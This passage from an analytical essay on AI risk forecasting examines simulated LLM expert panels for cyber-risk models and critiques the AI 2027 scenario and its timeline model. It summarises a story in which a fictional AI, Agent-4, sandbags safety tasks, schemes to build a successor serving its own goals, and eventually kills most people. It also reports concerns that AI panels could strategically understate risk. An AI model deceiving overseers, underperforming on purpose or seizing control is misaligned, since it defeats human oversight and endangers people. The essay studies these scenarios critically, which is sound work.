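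Each expert estimated ten factors in the scenario at five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates per round. Each estimate had four numbers, so each expert gave 400 numbers over two rounds, along with written reasons. The organisers had already reduced the work by leaving out steps that were at least 85 per cent likely to succeed without AI. The human panel covered only one of the nine types of attack because of this workload.

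The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Expected damage depends on the quantities as much as on the probabilities, so estimates of it are least certain for the most capable systems, which matter most to policy.

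Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they might if they took disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. The pessimist on Helmer's fusion question would have scored badly on this test, but a low correlation does not show that an expert was overconfident. Someone who knows more than the rest of the panel has good reason to be both far from the average and sure.

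Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure a third as large as the no-AI baseline and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of capability. Each of the nine experts accounts for a ninth of the simulated totals, so one slip can noticeably affect the result.

On average, the simulated totals showed a large increase in damage from AI, but a minority of very high values had raised that average above at least three quarters of the totals. Murray and colleagues described their numbers as illustrative and advised against basing decisions on them.

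### How errors multiply

The factors are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. The table shows the result if the invented figures from earlier are correct and experts estimate each factor at twice its true value.

| Factor | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 100 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% |
| Damage from each success | $200,000 | $400,000 |
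| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $160 million |

Four errors that might each look tolerable make the total 16 times too high. Errors also multiply within the estimate of an attack's chance of success. If an attack has seven steps and experts judge each step 10 per cent likelier to succeed than it is, their estimate of the overall chance is nearly twice what it should be.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the four estimates is equally likely to be double or half the truth, and the errors are independent, the total is exactly right in 6 of the 16 possible combinations and off by a factor of 16 in only 2. But the average of the 16 totals is still about 2.4 times the truth, because overestimates add more dollars than underestimates take away. In practice, the errors are probably in the same direction, since an expert who overrates AI is likely to overrate its effect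 on every factor.

Comparisons of damage with and without AI are less sensitive to baseline errors than the totals are. If the baseline number of criminal groups is twice the true figure, and experts scale up from it, both totals double but their ratio stays the same. This supports Murray and colleagues' view that the models are better suited to setting priorities than to forecasting losses. Comparisons are still vulnerable to errors in the experts' judgement of AI itself. If experts wrongly think that AI raises each of the four factors by half, they will report a fivefold increase in damage when there has been none.

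### Replacing the experts with language models

For the other eight types of attack, Murray and colleagues wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, answer as each of them. They used one round because a second round had not significantly changed the quality of the estimates in early trials. The simulated experts received no feedback, so the method pooled separate answers and was not a Delphi exercise.

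The simulated panel also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, which allowed a comparison with the nine people on the human panel. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences. The simulated panel's totals, which are what a policy-maker would see, could therefore be less than a tenth of the human panel's, even though the two panels agreed closely on most of the factors.

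The simulated panel also gave ranges that were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, and this flaw affected the main results. The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They reduced it in the other two, which were espionage by an elite state unit and ransomware attacks on large companies. Some of the simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues traced part of the reduction to the ranges.

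The formula for the mean of a quantity shows how this can happen. If *a* and *b* are the lower and upper limits of the fitted curve and *m* is its most likely value, the mean is:

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity has limits of 1 and 30 and a most likely value of 2. Its mean is (1 + 8 + 30)/6, or 6.5. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 2.5 but gives limits of 1 and 4, the mean falls to 2.5, which counts as an improvement even though the higher most likely value was meant to show that AI makes things worse.

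### How "Scalable Delphi" works

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) came closer to the original method. A language model answers as each of five experts, who might include a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each expert receives the same evidence and separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and a rationale. Another instance of a language model acts as organiser and writes anonymous feedback, and the five then revise their answers.

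Simulated panels are attractive because they are faster and cheaper than panels of people. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi with human experts takes three to four months, and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A simulated panel can answer hundreds of questions and start again whenever the evidence changes.

The true values of most of these quantities are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz set tests that any reliable panel should pass. In the main test, they hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. They used BountyBench, Cybench and a third benchmark, CyberGym. The table gives the average error in percentage points for panels run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

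| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Predicted and true scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. With a weaker model, Llama-4 Maverick, the correlation on Cybench was only 0.74. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlations within each type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the panels were using the evidence and not just finding patterns in the numbers.

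These are good results, but the task differs from the one in a risk model in three ways. The panels answered in a single round, so the test does not show whether feedback helps. Most of the improvement came from learning the names of the AI systems, but knowing which systems are strong is not enough to estimate how many criminals would use them. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than any the panel had seen, and risk models are used to forecast the effects of systems more capable than any so far.

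The panels' uncertainty estimates were less reliable than their best guesses. Their plausible ranges contained the true score between 39 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated.

### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, from March 2025, experts estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with the help of increasingly capable AI systems. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the two human panels by 5 percentage points on average, and the Opus panel differed from the same human panel by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. A simulated panel can therefore agree well with one group of experts and badly with another, and nobody knows which group was right.

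The second was the nine-expert ransomware study, which Fritz had co-authored. The simulated panels again matched people on probabilities and diverged on quantities. They also put the size of ransoms below the no-AI baseline. Their written rationales showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied two figures from the briefing, a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000, and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6 per cent of the human median at every level of AI capability.

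The best argument for simulated panels is that an organiser could now try a question on one before any expert sees it, whereas testing a new wording took Gordon and Helmer another two-month round. However, Lorenz and Fritz looked for the problem because the simulated answers disagreed with people's. If organisers investigate only disagreements, the final match between simulated and human answers will look better than it should. For a new question, they would have no human answers to alert them to a problem.

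The third study, from 2019, asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. Lorenz and Fritz describe the simulated panels' near-term estimates as close to the specialists', but under strong warming the simulated panels' median for 2050 was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' 120. For 2300, the two simulated panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations published after the original study, the GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by 11 to 28 per cent. This shows that organisers can easily update a simulated panel, but not whether the new figures are better.

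### Whether five simulated experts are five opinions

Averaging works best when people's errors are independent, but five characters played by one language model share that model's errors. In the first round of Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, different characters on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same character on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of experts. In the malware study, replacing all five specialists with five identical superforecasters moved the panel's estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

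The final agreement within such a panel provides almost no evidence. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five members' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 8 per cent, and averaging a thousand reduces it by only 10. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the spread of first-round answers and from the differences between models. Using different models adds variety better than using different characters, but developers train the models on much of the same text, so they may share errors too.

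Human experts are not independent either, since they read the same threat reports. But the nine people in the ransomware study disagreed more than the simulated panel did, and their wider disagreement probably better reflected how uncertain the question was.

Agreement between the two kinds of panel is also weak evidence of accuracy. A language model learns from what experts have written, so it may reproduce their estimates, including their mistakes. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues accept that comparing methods cannot rule out both being wrong.

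### Doubts from the 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe the field's unsolved problems. Murray and two of his co-authors on the ransomware study also worked on this paper, so some of the doubts it raises come from people with a stake in the method.

Jackson and colleagues' most distinctive worry is that organisers would be using AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems. As these systems become more capable and better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, their estimates might become biased, perhaps strategically. If a simulated panel consistently understated the risk, this would be hard to detect, because there are so few outcomes to compare its estimates with. Jackson and colleagues also expect policy-makers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even when the forecasts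 are equally good. They want human experts to oversee simulated panels, but people who know both AI and the relevant field are scarce.

Another problem affects human panels as well as simulated ones. Most risk models treat their factors as independent, although AI abilities tend to improve together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI triples both the number of attackers and their success rate, and otherwise it changes neither. Damage then either rises ninefold or stays the same, for an average of five times the original level. A model that treats the two factors as independent doubles each on average and estimates only four times the original damage. Modelling the links requires more estimates, since five factors have 10 pairs that might be linked and ten factors have 45. Drawing the values for all the factors from one expert at a time, as the SaferAI team does, captures some of these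 links without additional estimates.

Jackson and colleagues also warn that small changes in uncertain inputs can greatly change a model's output, and that models covering only a few types of attack will probably understate the total risk. They suggest comparing several models with different structures. If the models give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the possible defences in the same order, a government can still decide which defence to fund first. This is sensible as long as the models don't all rely on the same simulated panel.

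Murray and colleagues propose checking parts of a model against controlled trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers, and they hope to publish predictions for such trials in advance. One of their ransomware models implies that once AI systems can solve nearly everything in BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks of a common type, enough for security firms to notice. A rise in attacks would not by itself show that AI had caused it, because AI systems and criminals' methods will both have changed in the meantime. If attacks did not rise, that would count against the panel's estimates more strongly than a rise would support them, unless defences had improved enough to hide the effect.

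## AI 2027 and the return of the dated narrative scenario

In April 2025 five forecasters returned to Kahn's form, presenting their judgement as a story rather than in tables of numbers like those of the cyber risk models. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes, month by month for much of its length, how an American company might build machines far more capable than people by the end of 2027, and what might follow. Kahn had insisted that his scenarios were not predictions, but the five forecasters declared that their "goal is predictive accuracy" and included dates and figures that readers could check. By their own scoring, AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. They later put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent.

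The lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project to make such forecasts. Eli Lifland ranked first on a forecasting platform run by RAND. Thomas Larsen had founded a policy group, Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts in a livelier style.

### From unreliable assistants to Agent-4

The plot depends on a feedback loop. OpenBrain, a fictional company, concentrates on AI systems that can do AI research, so each system helps to build the next. AI 2027 measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in 1.5 weeks without AI. About half of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from more computing power, which the multiplier does not affect, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress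 only about five times as fast.

| Date in the story | What happens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI assistants can order food but often make mistakes | Not given |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 in its own research | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 writes code better than any person, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies | 4 |
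| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person | 50 |

Meanwhile, OpenBrain is racing China. In mid-2026 China's leader starts to merge the country's AI researchers into a collective led by the company DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, copying it in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. Each government treats the other's progress as a reason not to slow down.

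OpenBrain also loses control of Agent-4. Training rewards the system for completing difficult tasks and for appearing honest, since in most areas nobody can check whether its answers are honest. Agent-4 acquires goals of its own and plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve those goals instead of the company's. The safety team becomes suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, which suggests that the undisturbed system was holding back. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the government puts officials on a committee that oversees OpenBrain.

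### Two endings from one vote

The story then splits into two endings. In the one the AI Futures Project calls "race", the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to protect its interests. Politicians and generals come to rely on Agent-5's advice. The United States and China build up robot armies, then sign a peace agreement that replaces both countries' systems with a jointly designed AI. The agreement is a deal between the two sides' AIs, neither of which is loyal to people. In mid-2030 the new system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people occupy space it wants for factories and solar panels.

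In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories and brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies and find that they contradict one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems that reason in English its staff can read. People stay in control, but the outcome is still worrying. The President rejects a compromise with China, the government hands rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, and a small committee directs the most powerful technology in the world. By the early 2030s most countries have joined a world government that the United States controls.

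These futures diverge on whether two committee members change their votes. Kahn and Wiener wanted a scenario to show where each party could change the course of events, and the vote does this well. But it may also give readers a false idea of how likely each ending is. The writers finished the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way for people to remain in control from the same starting point. They do not present the endings as equally likely or recommend either one.

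### How the writers worked

Kokotajlo had tried the method before in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), an imaginary history of the next five years written for a workshop on such stories. He says he wrote the events of 2022 first, took them as given, wrote 2023, and so on. He argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events happen in order and aren't arranged to prove a point.

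AI 2027 also worked forwards. Its five writers wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and when they reached an ending they discarded the draft and started again. The slowdown ending broke Kokotajlo's rule, because the writers knew from the start that it had to leave people in control.

They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act for governments, companies or other parties and respond to one another. RAND's war games worked similarly. Players have to choose moves rather than comment on a draft, and other players may respond in ways the writers would never have thought of. The project reported that the exercises forced its members to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss AI. However, the organisers normally choose the starting position. If every game starts with AI about to automate research, even 25 games provide no evidence about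 whether that will happen.

More than 100 people commented on drafts of AI 2027, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical AI work. A Delphi organiser would have collected their estimates and published the spread. The writers instead chose which comments to use, and readers can't see how far the experts disagreed with the scenario or with each other.

### How the 2021 story fared

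The project said that Kokotajlo's earlier essay got many things wrong but was "surprisingly successful" overall. It listed four correct predictions, all made more than a year before ChatGPT appeared:

- Language models would become more capable by working through problems in writing before they answered.
- Developers would spend more computing power on each answer.
- The United States would impose sweeping controls on exports of AI chips.
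- Companies would spend $100 million on training a single model.

At least one of the essay's predictions came true early. Its entry for 2025 describes programs playing the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts, but in 2022 a program made by Meta finished in the top 10 percent of players in an online league.

These were specific predictions, and export controls were far from obvious in 2021. But the project drew up the list itself, and Kokotajlo was again the judge in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Besides, many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers now hear about this essay because it did well. Some of its success may be luck, as it was for the best guessers among Dalkey's students.

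Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge quickly from his story. In *What 2026 looks like* he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that had been more accurate. The challenge is reasonable for people who wrote competing stories, but not for those who think nobody can write an accurate five-year story, since they had no reason to write one.

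### The model behind the date

The writers did not choose March 2027 for the first superhuman coder by instinct alone. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines this milestone as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast has four main steps:

1. Extend a trend. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that they can complete with a given reliability. In early 2025 it reported that horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. The first method continues this trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.
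2. Estimate the date separately. The second method starts from the time when AI systems will reach the top of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between the test and an engineer's whole job.
3. Simulate. The forecasters put ranges on the uncertain quantities, and a computer turns them into a range of dates.
4. Adjust by judgement for things the models leave out, such as government intervention, a war over Taiwan, or a company in legal trouble.

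The final adjustment in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* moved the medians of three sets of forecasts from 2028, 2027 and 2032 to 2030, 2028 and 2033. The first set's adjusted median matches the one the project gives for Lifland, and its range runs from 2026 to beyond 2050. A forum version, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, stressed that all the forecasts gave 2027 a substantial chance, which is true, but 2027 is at the early end of very wide ranges.

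A second model covers the period after the superhuman coder. For each later milestone, the forecasters estimated how long people alone would take to reach it, then divided by the speed-up they expected from AI. A step that would take people five years takes six months if AI makes the work ten times as fast. The scenario therefore moves from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to a machine much better than the best person at every mental task in December.

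### Why the model moves so easily

In the first method, the answer depends heavily on whether the doublings keep getting faster, as the invented figures in the table illustrate. The table assumes that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) and counts forwards from April 2025. In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

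| Horizon in April 2025 | Every doubling takes four months | Doublings get faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | August 2029 | October 2027 |
| 15 seconds | August 2031 | March 2028 |

Going from 15 minutes to about 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings, or 52 months at a steady four months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 4 × (1 − 0.9¹³) / 0.1, or about 30 months. This small change in the curve brings the date forward by almost two years.

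Cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 seconds, which describes a vastly less capable system, adds two years to the steady forecast but only about five months to the accelerating one. In the accelerating forecast, the shrinking doubling times add up to at most 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by August 2028 whatever the starting horizon. Such a forecast depends mostly on the assumption of acceleration and very little on what AI systems can do today.

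This kind of curve, known as superexponential, was a main target of the best-known critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal (2025). The forecasters had revised their model eleven days before the critique came out, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models* agreed that nobody had justified the curve, and described trying out the model with the probability of such growth set to about zero. There is some case for acceleration, since METR's own data showed faster doubling from 2024 and AI may speed up its own development, but one change of pace is weak evidence for a curve that reaches infinity within a few years.

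The second method also has a weak point. A critic in the discussion *Comments on AI 2027* argued that people are bad at listing the skills a job requires, so they discover new gaps whenever AI closes the old ones. For example, people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. A respondent said that earlier tests had been more obviously far from the whole job than RE-Bench is, but accepted the chess example as a warning. The talking typewriter predicted by the 1973 panel, which arrived decades late, is another example.

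The forecasters defended publishing a flawed model, saying it let others see where their dates came from, criticise them and build something better. They thought theirs was the least bad model available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly sided with them, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. But one participant in the forum debate disagreed that a poor model is always better than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's.

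Publishing the code let critics run it, and the forecasters then changed it. By July 2025 their updates had moved the model's median a year and a half later. They also admitted that a graph in AI 2027 had shown a curve that the model did not properly produce. Critics could not have checked Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations this way, because the two gave no calculation.

### Marking the first year

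*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, compares the scenario with what happened. For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast the world had moved relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
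| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Rising | Well behind |

The coding score started at 72 per cent, so it gained only 2.5 of the 13 points the scenario predicted. Other forecasters were also wrong in both directions that year. In a survey, they expected a score of 88 per cent on the same test by December, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by half.

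The overall figure of 65 per cent depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged the categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent, because they thought computing power was a poorer guide to the pace of AI than capabilities. This choice made their own scenario look less accurate.

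One of the most important scores, for METR's time horizons, is also the least certain because it depends on which curve was the intended prediction. Measured at 80 per cent reliability, the horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that readers saw in 2025.

The AI 2027 project also judged most of the story's non-numerical predictions to be on pace, including unreliable assistants that few people used and coding systems that took instructions like employees. Some of these predictions were easy, and the project admitted that its description of how companies train AI systems to follow written rules was already true at publication. Nobody independent checked the project's verdicts. One reader objected that a lead of "0–2 months" means little if the graders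 don't name the leading company.

A single multiplier can account for events that happen in the predicted order but at a different speed. It can't correct structural errors, one of which concerns the narrow lead between companies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders weigh a pause against one Chinese rival, but with several American companies a few weeks apart, any of them might refuse to stop. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain.

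### How the expected dates changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65 per cent figure to move the later dates. In the story, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs from January to December 2027. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, and dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they put the transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

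The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives the higher estimate of 70 to 90 per cent. With that estimate, the same simple stretching, without the allowance for slower growth, would put the start of the transition between March and October 2027 and its end between May 2028 and March 2029. Choosing 65 rather than 90 per cent moves the start by about nine months and the end by more than a year, so neither figure is a good basis for precise dates.

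The writers' personal forecasts moved later during 2025. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after that, and Lifland about two. These dates aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones, because the project had switched to a somewhat less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder.

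The mid-2026 forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. That condition is useful for planning, but it means a late arrival will not count against the forecasts if companies or governments deliberately slow down.

### Whose prediction was 2027?

Many readers took the title as the writers' best guess at the date. In November 2025 the project added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, and 45 per cent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 30 per cent, and the median is 2029.

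Lifland explained more fully in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The year 2027 was never the shared median of all five writers, and by publication it was earlier than any of their medians.

The correction is fair, but it came seven months late. AI 2027 had the year in its title and could have printed the medians beside it. A single dated story encourages the mistake because it gives no sign that other years were possible. Publishing the same story with three different dates would have made the uncertainty clear, but the story would have been somewhat less forceful.

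### One path out of very many

The most basic objection is that, by the conjunction rule, a story with so many steps is bound to be improbable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, argued this soon after publication. The writers don't dispute it. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific hypothesis in detail is valuable "even if a particular one is unlikely".

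AI 2027 says that its 2027 transition, which takes about a year in the story, might plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A month-by-month account can follow only one path through this range, and an official who planned around the month of the leaked memo would be misusing it.

Still, AI could speed up AI research without the committee voting 6–4 or spies stealing Agent-2 in February. But the scenario gives no separate estimate for most of its steps, which makes it hard for readers to judge each one. Someone who rejects the robot factories may wrongly reject the whole scenario, and someone persuaded by the coding predictions may be just as confident about the biological weapons. The earlier experiments suggest that the second mistake is common, and Alexander's lively prose makes it easier to make.

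Critics can also answer with their own predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) said that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly frightening would have happened and AI would still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. These predictions are vaguer than the claims they oppose, and people will have to argue about what counts as "meaningful". But they were published in advance, and the AI Futures Project itself asked for rival scenarios and offered prizes for the best ones.

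### Whether the story could feed a race

According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read AI 2027, including the American Vice President, J. D. Vance. Influence on that scale could change the events the story describes. A forecast of war, the case Gordon and Helmer considered, may make war less likely, but a forecast of a race may make the race more likely.

Suppose that superhuman AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by some date if nobody forecasts it, and that every ten percentage points in a published forecast add five to that chance by making rivals hurry. In the notation used earlier, *f(x)* = 0.2 + 0.5*x*, and the consistent forecast is 40 per cent. The forecaster would be right, but half of the probability would come from the forecast. If the forecast instead made governments more cautious, the chance would fall below 20 per cent.

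AI 2027 could turn readers against an AI race or in favor of one. Nearly everyone dies in the race ending, so the plain moral is against racing. But much of the plot is about spies, stolen software and shrinking leads, which could convince a reader already worried about China that America must protect its lead at any cost. The President in the story draws this conclusion in both endings. No one has measured how the story changed its readers' views, so the concern is plausible but unproven.

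The writers have mainly answered with another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as showing what the team thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on making it safe. In July 2026 Larsen told Axios that the plan would spread the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). The new scenario makes the recommendation that AI 2027 deliberately left out. It is closer to advocacy than to forecasting, and if it failed to come true, that would show only that governments had not followed the advice.

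### Sets of scenarios for governments

Governments have mostly preferred several undated futures to one dated story. Before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, its Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. They combine different outcomes for a few large uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how well countries cooperate. In one scenario, AI disappoints its users, and in another, powerful systems that anyone can download cause serious harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries, later took a simpler approach, with four scenarios that differ in whether AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

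A minister can use a set of scenarios like the OECD's to choose a law on AI that would work whether progress stalled or accelerated. AI 2027 alone would show only how the law fared in one future. But a set that runs from stalling to accelerating can hardly be wrong, because nearly any outcome will resemble one of its scenarios. Like Shell's scenarios, it also leaves readers to guess how likely each one is. If the OECD had given its four scenarios probabilities of, say, 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent, people could compare them with other forecasts in 2030.

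| Form | What a reader can check | What a reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Dated story | Each event, as its date passes | How likely the path was to begin with |
| Timeline model | The assumptions, the code and the fit with past data | A very wide range of dates, for many years |
| Set of alternatives | Whether a policy works in each of them | Which one was likelier, unless the writers give probabilities |
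| Tabletop exercise | Whether a second group of players acts as the first did | Whether real officials would do the same |

AI 2027 can be checked on more points than the others, and sooner. By the end of 2026 readers can see whether a leading AI company has reached $55 billion in annual revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion, whether the American stock market has risen 30 per cent that year, and whether 10,000 people have marched against AI in Washington. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that even these results would settle whether the transition will begin in 2027.

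Other parts of the story are much harder to test. Governments and companies might conceal the theft of an AI system for years. The story's central claim is that an AI system could pass its safety tests while working against its makers, and its results would then look the same as a trustworthy system's. A commenter on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a system shares its makers' goals "until something goes properly wrong".
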